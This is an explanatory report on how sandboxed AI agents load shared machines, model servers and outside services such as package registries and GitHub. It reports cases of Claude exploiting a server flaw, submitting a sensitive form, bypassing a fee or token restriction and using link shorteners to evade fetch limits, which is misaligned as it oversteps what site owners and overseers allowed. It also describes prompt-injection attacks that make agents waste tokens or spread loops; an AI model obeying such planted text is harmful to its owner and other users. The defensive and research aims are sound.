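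TenonAgent can also shut down a sandbox while its agent waits for the model, and rebuild it from saved files when the next command is ready. This frees the memory that waiting agents would otherwise hold. It is safe only if the agent has left nothing important running, such as a test server or an open database connection. That was true after 93.4% of commands in a set of software tasks and after all commands in the scientific tasks. The method loses much of its advantage when the next command can't wait for a rebuild, or when models respond so quickly that there is little idle time.

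Zhang and colleagues also ran live agents, using two Qwen models and repeating each setting five times. Tasks finished sooner under TenonAgent, and the agents solved about as many as before. These runs are better evidence than replays alone, because a live agent can change what it does in response to delays.

### Sharing processors at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's production statistics help explain why operators accept these risks. About 90% of sandboxes average no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request. One machine has run 3,200 containers. If each requested four cores, as in DeepSeek's sample request, the requests would total 12,800 cores, while DeepSeek's machines average about 190. Even 5% of 12,800 would be 640 cores, so the containers on such a crowded machine must request fewer than four cores each or use much less than 5% of what they request.

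Other measurements show that agents' sandboxes are idle most of the time. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports data from more than 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform, which were mostly idle but had sharp bursts of processor and memory use when tools ran. In two groups of Amazon's training runs, sandboxes spent 74–91% of the time waiting for the model's next action. Yan and colleagues nevertheless chose not to overcommit during the idle time.

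Low average use doesn't prevent interference at busy moments. Huang and colleagues found that a chess-playing agent with a time limit for each move slowed by 45.2% when background work took up 50% of the machine, the highest level they tested.

Giving the chess agent priority over the background work improved its times by at most 3.4%. Priority doesn't stop background work from running on the core's other thread. Giving the agent priority and also keeping unrelated background work off that thread reduced the slowdown to 17.3%.

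Huang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining slowdown to memory bandwidth, the shared cache and processors running more slowly when many cores are busy. They considered the slowdown tolerable and didn't limit memory bandwidth. Their experiment used only one application, and an agent without time limits might need less protection. But the experiment shows that a processor quota doesn't guarantee a particular speed, because an agent can receive all its processor time and still get less done.

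DeepSeek also relieves crowding without tightening anyone's limits. When its own machines are more than 80% busy, it sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines. In one unit of its platform, 200 rented machines absorb about 30% of the overflow at peak times. DeepSeek pays for this extra capacity, and can only use it for containers whose files it has already copied to the cloud.

### How limits change what agents achieve

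Tighter limits protect neighbours, but they can make an agent look less capable. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out with typed commands, didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends how much processor capacity and memory each task should have. Anthropic had used these amounts as both the guaranteed minimum and the hard limit, so a task could be ended for briefly using too much memory. The leaderboard's sandboxes let tasks exceed these amounts temporarily.

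The six resource settings ranged from this strict one to no limit, and Anthropic used the same Claude model, tasks and surrounding software in all of them.

| Hard limit | Tasks that failed from infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

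Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes but did not clearly raise the success rate, because most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely then reduced infrastructure errors by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The agent was now solving tasks with methods that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

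In one task, agents had to fit a statistical model. Some models began by installing a standard set of data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others, without being told to, used a leaner solution that needed only Python's built-in tools. A memory limit therefore penalises some models more than others, depending on which approach they try first.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes that need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 percentage points. How much a quota limits an agent's performance depends heavily on its task.

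Anthropic recommends setting the guarantee and the hard limit separately, and for Terminal-Bench 2.0 it suggests a hard limit of three times each task's recommended amount. This reduced infrastructure errors by about two thirds without making the tasks noticeably easier. This limit doesn't conflict with the finding that an agent's peak can be 15 times its own average, because it is a multiple of the recommended amount, not of the average. Anthropic measured only the agents' results, not the effect on neighbours, so an operator can't assume the same margin is safe on a crowded machine.

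For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and chose settings that didn't affect the scores. They also gave agents eight hours for every task. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but the scores describe agents that rarely run short of time or memory. On a shared machine with tight quotas, the same agents may solve fewer tasks, and a model that tends to use fewer resources may overtake one with a higher benchmark score.

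## Can an outsider make an agent exhaust what it shares?

Operators base quotas on what agents normally use, but an outsider can make an agent use more by changing what it reads. Text in a web page, tool result or message can lead the model to reason for longer or call more tools without attempting anything the sandbox forbids. The agent may still finish its task, so a check of its permissions or its final answer will probably find nothing wrong.

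In 2024, researchers mostly tried to make a model write one very long answer, for example by poisoning its training data. Related early work pushed agents into repeated or irrelevant actions, which often made the task fail. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single answer can't exceed the model's maximum length, but an agent can write up to that length at each step. In the paper's tests, the maximum was 16,384 tokens, and a malicious tool made agents write roughly 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per query, usually while still completing the task. Two safety models that read the full record of each session flagged fewer than 3% of these sessions.

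### Longer reasoning

In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) slowed agents down by making them reason for longer. A short piece of text leads the agent to open a web page that the attacker controls. The page contains a difficult problem that looks relevant to the task, and content that keeps the agent reasoning at length in later steps. The agent works on the problem and then returns to the user's task.

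The researchers tested agents that shopped online, handled email or operated a computer. These are the results for shopping, once the agent had opened the page:

| Model | Normal time | Time under attack | Increase in reasoning tokens | Accuracy, normal and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 s | 170 s | 5.1 times | 92%, 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30 s | 325 s | 9.7 times | 95%, 96% |
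| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 s | 310 s | 9.1 times | 96%, 96% |

Getting the agent to open the page was harder. The researchers succeeded in 89–95% of attempts when they had the model's weights and could calculate how each change of wording affected its output, but in 39–58% when they could only send requests to a company's model. Some agents opened the page but didn't take up the problem, so Li, Mu and colleagues estimate overall success by multiplying the rates for the two steps. This gives at best about 87% for the Llama shopping agent and 48% for the GPT-3.5 one. The 87% figure may be too high, because in another of their tests with the same agent and model, only 74% of attempts opened the page.

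The attack also takes some preparation. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, finding a text that worked cost about $10 in fees, and tuning the page took 900 trial runs of the agent. That is a lot of effort to delay one purchase by two and a half minutes, though it might be worthwhile if many agents read the same text. All three models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the success rates may not apply to newer models.

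### Content that the owner pays for at every step

Model providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. Many agent programs send the whole list of messages again at each step, so the owner pays for an early tool result many times. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. If the initial prompt has P tokens and every tool result adds T, the model reads the following total over N calls:

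N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

If an agent starts with a 1,000-token prompt, adds 2,000 tokens with each call, and resends the full history every time, ten calls use 100,000 tokens of input and twenty use 400,000. Doubling the number of calls therefore quadruples the input. This happens in ordinary work too, but an attacker who controls a tool that the agent already uses can make it worse. The attacker can pad the tool's results so that each call adds more tokens, or suggest that there is more to fetch so that the agent makes more calls.

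In a small test, the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to the first result of a document search. Each later call then contained about 400 extra tokens, even though the later results had no padding. When they padded every result, the extra input grew to 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens over the next three calls. The agent found the right document in all eight sessions.

Across the study's 243 sessions with six families of models, the largest total input was 14,293 times the input of the same session's first call. This ratio is a weak measure of an attack's effect, because a long session that starts with a very short prompt will produce a large ratio even without an attack. In a fairer comparison between four-step attacks and ordinary four-step sessions, the simplest attack raised the cost by 25% with one provider and 31% with another. Longer attacks can cost much more. Among 69 attack sessions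 with known prices, the median cost was 72 cents and the highest was $3.40, while the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost 2.5 cents.

The agent's total input depends more on how long it keeps going than on how much padding it gets at the start. With Llama-3.3-70B, every session with constant padding ended within two steps, and total input averaged 23 times the first call's input. When an attack began with small results and enlarged them later, total input averaged 386 times the first call's.

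The program running an agent could save money by deleting old tool results, but the agent may need them. On tasks that depended on earlier records, agents completed only 2 of 12 when the program deleted old results. When it replaced them with short, rule-based summaries, agents completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. On separate tasks with padded results, keeping the full history cost 21–36% more than deleting or summarising it. Summaries therefore seem a good first defence, though they don't limit how many further calls the agent makes.

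### Loops that spread between agents

Agents that exchange messages can also spread an attack. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a message that makes an agent repeat a useless response and forward the message to every agent it can contact. Those agents then do the same. An attacker who reaches one agent can therefore affect any agent connected to it, directly or through other agents.

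The researchers tested this with AutoGen and Camel, two popular frameworks for building groups of agents. They started each attack at a random agent and measured what share of the group became stuck. In groups of ten where every agent saw the others' messages, the share ranged from 30% with GPT-3.5-Turbo on AutoGen to 92% with GPT-4o-mini on Camel. The attack peaked in about two turns.

CORBA also worked when agents could talk only to certain others. In chains, rings, trees, stars and random networks, it blocked between 57% and 98% of agents, compared with 32–82% for a simpler instruction to repeat an action and tell others to do the same. CORBA spread fastest in star networks, probably because the agent in the middle is connected to all the others. But the simpler instruction sometimes did better when everyone saw all the messages. In groups of five using GPT-3.5-Turbo on AutoGen, it blocked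 74% of agents, while CORBA blocked 22%.

These figures measure how many agents stopped doing useful work and how quickly, but not how many tokens were wasted. That number could be small even in a long loop, as it was in the nine-day exchange in "Agents of Chaos". The clearest loss is therefore the work the whole group fails to do.

### Who bears the cost

The agent's owner pays for the extra tokens. The owner's other agents may suffer next if they share the account's token limit. Other customers suffer only if the servers that run the model run short of a resource. The evidence for this is thin and comes from test servers that researchers ran themselves.

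One reason to expect little harm is that modern servers work on many requests at once and can start another whenever one ends, so short requests don't have to wait for long ones to finish. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested a server on which 50–75% of the requests came from an attack designed to produce very long answers. Normal users waited only 3–5.7% longer for the first token of their answer, and later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly.

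The result changes when memory runs out. For each active request, the server stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far in the key-value cache, which takes up graphics processor memory shared by all customers' requests. When the cache is full, new requests have to wait. The server may also interrupt a running request and later redo part of its work. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that keeps the cache full. With one small model, the average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 seconds to between 11 and 36 seconds. With another, it rose from 0.13 seconds to more than 97. The attacker spent less than a dollar in each test.

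That attacker was a direct customer who adjusted requests to the server's load, which an agent misled by a web page wouldn't do. The older attacks in the same experiment are a better guide to such an agent because they produced long answers without regard to load. In those attacks, the average wait barely changed or rose to as much as 13 seconds, depending on the attack and the model. The server also had no per-customer quota and used a single graphics processor for these tests. When the researchers spread a model over eight processors, the attack largely stopped working. A large commercial service probably has more spare memory and stricter limits than the test server.

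Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tested how agents misled by a malicious tool affected an ordinary job on the same machine, which had eight H200 graphics processors. With Llama-3.3-70B, the job slowed from 3,594 tokens a second to 1,672, and across six models it lost about half its speed on average. Peak use of the key-value cache, typically below 1% before, rose to between 35% and 74%. The machine handled 25 queries at a time, so the slowdown probably came from many misled agents together. A single misled agent among thousands of customers would have a much smaller effect, but a popular tool that turned malicious could mislead many agents at once.

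### How a token limit can stop the task

A limit on total tokens caps the owner's loss, but it also gives an attacker a way to stop the task. The attacker only has to waste more tokens than the difference between the limit and what the task needs. If the task needs 180,000 tokens and the limit is 300,000, wasting more than 120,000 leaves the agent with too few to finish. Without a limit, it might have finished at a higher price. Raising the limit makes the task harder to stop but increases the possible loss.

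If several agents share one budget, a single misled agent can use it up and stop them all.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tried limits on tokens and on tool calls. These capped consumption, but the attack adapted and used as much of the allowance as it could, usually without making the task fail. Li, Mu and colleagues argue that no fixed limit solves the problem, because hard tasks legitimately need a lot of reasoning. A strict limit cuts those tasks off, and a generous one lets an attacker spread the waste over many steps.

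In a test by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, a fixed spending limit of ten cents stopped 9 of 24 legitimate tasks early, all after they had completed nine of their ten stages. When the program could check the agent's progress and then raise the limit to as much as 16 cents, 22 of the 24 finished. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking progress and how much from allowing more money.

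### A ledger that the agent can't alter

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that tries to limit an agent's token use while still letting it finish its task. A trusted program outside the agent divides the task into fixed subtasks and tracks token use. Each subtask gets one allowance, based on the upper end of what similar tasks used in ordinary runs. The agent can't get another by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask. The program unlocks the next subtask only after checking the previous one's result in the actual database, so the agent can't advance just by claiming to have finished.

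Every model call goes through a gateway, which first reserves the most tokens the call could use. If the input has 5,000 tokens and the answer may have up to 16,000, the gateway reserves 21,000 from the subtask's allowance. If the answer has only 1,000, the gateway returns the unused 15,000. Total token use therefore can't exceed the overall limit, as long as no call bypasses the gateway.

The program also sets aside 10% of the total for subtasks that run out of tokens or get stuck. It can restart them at most three times in a run, using records it has verified and leaving out suspicious content.

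The researchers tested the defence on 127 customer-service and similar tasks. When there was no attack, it interfered little with legitimate work. Agents using Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks with or without it, and used almost the same number of tokens (about 180,000 on average). Agents using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 86% with the defence and 83% without it. The success rate fell on some kinds of task, such as retail tasks with Qwen, where it went from 69% to 64%.

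The benefit under attack depended on the kind of attack. These are the results for Qwen at the highest intensity of each:

| Attack | Average tokens, undefended | Average tokens, defended | Effect of the defence on task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | fell from 57% to 43% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | fell by 3 percentage points |
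| Repeated false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | rose from 43% to 48% |

The defence worked best against oversized results, saving 77% of tokens. It saved only 5% against false errors, partly because that attack added few tokens. Under the heaviest persistent padding, it saved 23% of tokens but lowered the task success rate by 14 percentage points, which many owners would consider a bad trade.

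The reserve for restarting subtasks was essential. Without it, only 21–31% of attacked tasks succeeded on average, depending on the attack, compared with 55–64% with it. Even the undefended agent completed 57% of its tasks under the heaviest padding. A strict ledger with no means of recovery can therefore cause the same harm as an attack by stopping tasks that would otherwise have finished.

The design suits work such as changing a flight booking, where an operator knows the subtasks in advance and a database shows whether each one is complete. It would be harder to use with a coding agent, which often discovers what it needs to do only as it works.

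## What happens to outside services when many sandboxed agents call them?

Coding agents often need libraries and other files that their sandboxes don't contain, so operators commonly let sandboxes reach package registries (public indexes such as PyPI and npm), code hosts such as GitHub, and documentation sites. The organisations that run these services have no say in the operator's quotas and usually can't tell how many agents are behind a request. They have published plenty of evidence that automated traffic strains their services, but very little on how much of that traffic comes from sandboxed agents.

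### Downloading the same files again

A package manager normally keeps a copy of what it downloads, so a developer's laptop fetches most packages only once. A fresh sandbox starts without those copies, and anything it downloads usually disappears when the task ends. If a thousand sandboxes need the same library, they may download it a thousand times.

If each of the 32,000 sandboxes in one of DeepSeek's largest jobs downloaded 200 MB of packages, an illustrative figure, the total would be

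32,000 × 200 MB = 6.4 TB

Spread over ten minutes, that is about 85 gigabits a second. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on a later model, mentions demand for millions of sandboxes at once. Each million would add another 200 TB of traffic if every sandbox started with nothing downloaded.

Some downloads have little to do with installing what a project needs. Huang and colleagues found that some agents hoped to find a finished version of what they had been asked to write. These agents fetched newer releases of packages, and used a service meant for Go programming language modules to fetch code from GitHub. DeepSeek's network rules can block an entire registry, but they don't distinguish necessary downloads from wasteful ones.

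A caching mirror avoids most of the repetition. It fetches a file from the public registry the first time a sandbox asks for it and serves later requests from its own copy. If all 32,000 sandboxes needed the same packages, the registry would send 200 MB instead of 6.4 TB. The mirror saves less when tasks need different packages. Within a single DeepSeek job, the median container image (the set of files a container starts from) served only three sandboxes. If each set of packages also served three sandboxes, and no two sets overlapped, the mirror would still fetch about 2.1 TB. Real projects share many popular libraries, so the actual total would probably be lower.

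Operators can also install packages in advance. At DeepSeek, an agent can set up a project once and save the result, and later sandboxes start from the saved copy. This works better for training, where the same tasks recur, than for a customer's agent that opens an unfamiliar project.

The 6.4 TB still has to cross the operator's own network, and agents can overload the mirror itself, as happened with OpenAI's package server. A mirror may also keep serving an old release after the registry has published a security fix or removed a malicious package. It helps only with files that stay the same between requests, so it doesn't help with most searches or changes to data.

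### One address for many agents

A hundred agents that share one gateway's public address may look like a single, very busy visitor to an outside site. Many sites limit how many requests they accept from each address.

Suppose a site allows 5,000 requests an hour per address, and a hundred sandboxed agents behind one gateway make 40 each. Their total of 4,000 is within the limit. If another agent behind the gateway gets stuck in a loop and sends two requests a second, the group uses up the hour's allowance in about 27 minutes. For the other 33 minutes, the site refuses requests from all 101 agents. If it bans the address, they may lose access for days.

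The hundred well-behaved agents can't easily find out what went wrong, because their sandboxes still allow the site and none of them has made many requests. The gateway can identify which sandbox sent each request, so the operator can divide the allowance before the site has to enforce it. An equal split gives each agent 49 requests an hour, enough for the hundred that need 40. The looping agent would use up its share in about 25 seconds without affecting the others.

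Separate logins can also help, because a site can then count requests by account. GitHub's availability report for December 2025 describes a traffic spike, aimed mostly at search, that did not affect signed-in traffic. But if all the agents use one account, they share its request limit, just as they would share the limit on a single IP address.

Operators could instead spread their agents over many addresses. This reduces the risk that one ban stops everyone, but it also gets around the limit the site set to protect itself.

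### What registries and code hosts have recorded

In September 2025, several organisations that run registries signed a joint statement, the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). They complained that companies' automated builds often run without caching or any limit on their speed. They wrote that generative and agentic AI was adding a further explosion of "machine-driven, often wasteful automated usage", but called the situation "not (yet) a crisis".

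OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) projects that registries will serve over ten trillion downloads in 2026, or more than a billion an hour. If the 200 MB in the earlier example consisted of 50 packages, the whole job would make 1.6 million downloads, about as many as registries would serve in five seconds. One careless operator is therefore unlikely to matter much to the registries as a whole, though a sudden burst could still strain a small registry.

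Neither statement includes an estimate of the share of downloads that comes from agents. The Rust Foundation, which announced a working group on paying for registries, put total downloads for 2025 at close to ten trillion. These rounded figures are compatible with only modest growth in 2026, so they don't show that agents have already transformed demand for downloads. The registries also have a reason to stress the burden, because they are asking for money.

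Publishing may be growing faster. PyPI gained about 356 new packages a day in 2025 (130,000 in total) and nearly 900 a day in 2026. OpenSSF attributes much of the pressure on registries to AI, including attackers who use it to produce malicious packages. Small paid teams and volunteers have to find and remove these packages, and their time is also a shared resource.

GitHub attributes its growth more directly to agents. In October 2025 it began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale, mainly because agents' share of software development had grown sharply since December. Each code change an agent proposes can create work for file storage, search, permissions, automated tests, notifications and several databases. In its availability report for May 2026, GitHub again said that AI-assisted and agentic work drives the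 growth "in large part".

| Monthly activity on GitHub | Peak reported in April 2026 | Reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes merged | 90 million | about 130 million |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 billion | about 2.9 billion |
| New projects | 20 million | about 24 million |

An independent count suggests a smaller role for agents, at least in public projects. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports that weekly public commits rose from 27.7 million in late September 2025 to 57.8 million in mid-March 2026. Commits attributed to Claude Code rose from 180,000 to 2.6 million, which accounts for only about 8% of the total growth. All AI coding tools together made roughly 5% of public commits in March.

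The two accounts may both be right. A count like this misses private projects and agents whose commits carry no label. Commits are also a poor measure of load, because an agent may download a large project and search it many times before it makes one commit. GitHub can see that traffic but hasn't published a breakdown.

The growth contributed to at least one outage. On August 17, 2026, traffic reached a new peak and a component in one of GitHub's data centres failed to keep up. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* says the disruption lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes, and retries from its own AI coding service slowed part of the recovery. GitHub attributes the outage to its failure to add capacity in time and doesn't say how much of the peak came from agents. The two incidents it described in April had other causes. One came from a software error, and the other from an overload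 that was probably a botnet attack.

### Crawlers are a different problem

Public sites also get heavy traffic from crawlers, programs that copy large numbers of pages, often to train AI models. Crawlers do this whether or not anyone has asked a question about the site, whereas an agent usually visits to find information for a task and may need only a few pages. Research on crawlers therefore shows how automated requests burden a site, but not how much of that burden comes from agents.

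The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published the clearest figures. In a text reprinted by The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, the foundation attributed the growth in demand for images and video largely to programs collecting images for AI models. Bots produced 65% of its most expensive traffic. According to the foundation's slides, bandwidth had increased by 50% since January 2024, also largely because of bots.

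Requests for obscure pages put more load on a website's main data centres than requests for popular ones, because obscure pages are less likely to be stored in a nearby cache. People tend to read the same popular pages, but a bot that collects everything requests the obscure ones too. Crawlers even visit Wikimedia's bug tracker and code review site. An agent researching an unusual question could add the same kind of load on a much smaller scale, and ten thousand agents with different questions might begin to load a site the way a crawler does.

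Services often can't tell whether traffic comes from agents, crawlers or attackers. In June 2026, unusual traffic caused errors at GitHub until engineers blocked it. GitHub's availability report for that month refers to an "anomalous traffic pattern" and proposes changes to parts of the site that serve both signed-out users and automated workflows. Neither detail shows which kind of sender was responsible.

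### Harm on real websites without overload

Anthropic has looked for cases in which its own agents misbehaved on other people's sites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups what it found into four categories:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
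- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages

None of the categories concerns overload, and Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. Claude's use of link shorteners comes closest, because a limit on one tool led it to use other people's free services for a purpose their operators hadn't intended. The operator of one such service, da.gd, contacted Anthropic, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026).

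This is weak evidence that agents rarely overload websites. Anthropic looked for unintended actions in transcripts, each of which shows what one agent did. If a thousand agents each fetch ten pages from a small site, every transcript may look harmless, and only the site's own records would show the total. Rijo also notes that Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts it reviewed or how many incidents it found.

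### Identification, limits and payment

A site that can identify which visitors are agents can give them their own request limit, direct them to a version of a page that uses fewer computing resources, or contact the company responsible. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, found that Claude's tool for fetching pages identifies itself as "Claude-User" in its requests.

An outside service can also refuse requests from agents. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small set of tests run over two days in September. CNN's site rejected a request that identified itself as Claude but returned a normal page to an ordinary request. An agent that identifies itself may therefore get less done than one that pretends to be a person, which gives operators a reason to hide their agents. The name is also just text that any program can copy, so a site can't rely on it to recognise honest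 visitors.

Operators can also limit their own agents' requests. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a version released in September 2025, describes a cap, off by default, on how many pages Claude may fetch while answering one request. Even with a cap of ten, a thousand simultaneous requests could fetch 10,000 pages, all from the same site. To protect that site, the operator would need a limit across all its agents, and separate operators would still not know about one another's traffic.

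The registries want companies that download heavily to pay, while individuals keep free access. The payments would fund more capacity, and this seems fairer than relying on donations, but small charges may not discourage waste. OpenSSF puts the cost of running registries at millions of dollars a year. Even if it were $50 million, ten trillion downloads would cost an average of $5 per million. The 1.6 million downloads in the example would then cost $8, too little to persuade most operators to set up a mirror. A charge based on the amount of data would probably be higher, but still small compared with the cost of training a model.

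Services also need time to turn money into capacity. GitHub had added more than three million processor cores by August and still had a long outage. Fees work only if agents pay them, and in one of the cases Anthropic disclosed, Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

### How courts have treated burdensome requests

Before language-model agents existed, American courts had to decide when requests to a public server that seem permitted become unlawful. Two California cases applied trespass to chattels, an old legal claim against someone who interferes with another person's movable property. In both cases, the property was a company's computers.

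In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), the defendant ran a website that collected auction listings from many sources. Its bot visited eBay about 100,000 times a day and accounted for up to about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. eBay asked Bidder's Edge to stop and blocked 169 IP addresses it believed the bot was using, but Bidder's Edge kept going through other addresses. No evidence showed that its bot alone had crashed or noticeably slowed the site.

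The federal judge, Ronald Whyte, nevertheless issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. He was mainly concerned that if the law allowed this bot, other companies would probably send their own, and together the bots could slow eBay's site or make it unavailable. The two companies later settled, so no trial tested that prediction.

Intel v. Hamidi (2003) set a stricter standard. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff over almost two years. The emails didn't damage or slow Intel's computers. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Hamidi, holding that a sender is liable for this kind of trespass only if the messages harm the computer system or interfere with its working, or threaten to do so. The court didn't count the time Intel's employees had spent reading the emails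 or trying to block them as harm to the system.

The court read the eBay decision as a case of threatened harm, because the judge had relied on what would happen if others copied the bot. It didn't treat that decision as wrong, but it rejected the broader idea that any unwanted use of a server's capacity is enough for liability. A website that sues an agent's operator in California would therefore need evidence of slower service, or a convincing argument that slower service will follow.

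The imitation argument fits agents well, since their requests often do little harm until many operators send them at once. The argument is easier to apply to a company with 32,000 sandboxes than to 32,000 customers who each run one agent, because each customer makes a tiny share of the requests and a court order against one wouldn't relieve the site. A judge would also have to decide how likely imitation is. In 2000, the court had to predict what a few rival auction sites would do, whereas GitHub can now show that its traffic has already grown.

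A more recent case involved an AI agent, although it wasn't about load. In March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep the agent in its Comet browser out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. The customers had given the agent permission, but Amazon had not. The judge found that Amazon would probably win its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. An appeals court paused the order later that month.

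That law requires a loss of at least $5,000. Amazon could count the hours its staff had spent building tools to block the agent, a kind of cost that Intel couldn't use against Hamidi. So a site that has clearly forbidden an agent may not need to show that its servers slowed down. This would be little help to a public registry, which wants agents to keep downloading packages, but each one less often.

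## Can an agent be penalised for its effects on shared resources?

An impact penalty changes what an agent is trying to achieve, whereas quotas, blocked addresses and court orders restrain it from outside. Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, so a designer can reduce the reward when an agent disturbs the world more than its task requires. Researchers worked out most of the formulas for these penalties between 2015 and 2021 and tried them in small simulated worlds. The closest tests on language-model agents date from 2026, and they penalise rule-breaking and unethical choices, not load on a shared machine. Applying the formulas to a connection table therefore relies on calculation rather than experimental results.

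### Low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a powerful AI to be safe even if its designers gave it a careless goal. They proposed the utility function

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on everything else, and μ sets how much the impact matters. They recommend capping u at a level the AI can nearly reach, so that a huge gain can never justify a huge impact.

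To define R, they compare the world as it is when the AI has been turned on (event X) with the world in which it never was. Any action moves some atoms, so they describe each world by a long list of varied facts V, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R is the largest change in the probability of any combination of those facts:

R = max |P(V given X) − P(V given not X)|

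An AI that seized control of the economy would disturb many items on the list, but a spam filter would disturb almost none. A list for a shared computer would be shorter and easier to write, with items such as free memory, queue lengths and free entries in each table. It would still be long, since Yang and colleagues identified 1,010 exhaustible kernel resources.

The obvious way to choose μ is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be very narrow, or may not exist, so one small reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to behaving dangerously.

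They also foresaw that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and suggested making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the same indifference to let two AIs have a large effect together. Each AI supplies one coordinate for a laser that must deflect an asteroid. Each assumes that the other is switched off and that the laser will therefore miss whatever it does. Because its own output then appears to have no impact, each AI cooperates, and the laser deflects the asteroid. On a crowded gateway, this indifference would backfire. If five agents each used 60,000 of the table's 262,144 entries, each would assume it was alone and count no harm to anyone, although together they would need 300,000 entries.

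### Scoring lost options

Later measures score what an agent can still do after it has acted. The simplest penalises an agent if it can no longer return to the starting state. That penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, fixed this by counting every state that the agent has put out of reach:

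d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible states s. The measure compares the current state, sₜ, with a baseline state, s′. R(x; y) is 1 if x and y are the same state, 0 if the agent can't get from x to y, and γᴺ if the quickest route takes N steps, where γ is slightly below 1. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times d. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

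Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. In the averaged form that Turner used a year later, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

(λ/N) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no action)|

The designer supplies N auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still collect on goal i. The goals can be random because breaking a machine hampers many goals, probably including the one the designer intended but failed to specify. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough.

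This penalty also applies when the agent becomes more able to achieve its goals, because an agent that disables its off switch can do more than one that lets people turn it off. A penalty only on losses of ability would not penalise the agent for disabling the switch.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the reason why side effects matter, which is that someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. They add a bonus for each task the agent might get next, weighted by how likely that task is. If the agent would need n steps to complete it from the current state, and n′ steps from the baseline state, the bonus is proportional to

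γ^max(n, n′)

Taking the larger number means the agent gains nothing by making future tasks easier than they would otherwise have been. In a world without chance events, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

### Choosing the baseline

All these measures depend on the baseline, and a bad baseline rewards strange behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a 2018 paper with two conveyor belts.

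A dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the sushi still exists, the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt and keep it from the customer. In a second example, a vase travels towards the edge of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the baseline is inaction, meaning what would have happened without the agent, the vase should be broken by now, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to smash.

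Turner and colleagues proposed a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase and then has no reason to undo the move. The table shows how agents behaved under a relative reachability penalty that takes into account the time needed to reach each state.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the dish away | rescues the vase |
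| Inaction | leaves the dish alone | rescues the vase, then breaks it |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the dish alone | rescues the vase |

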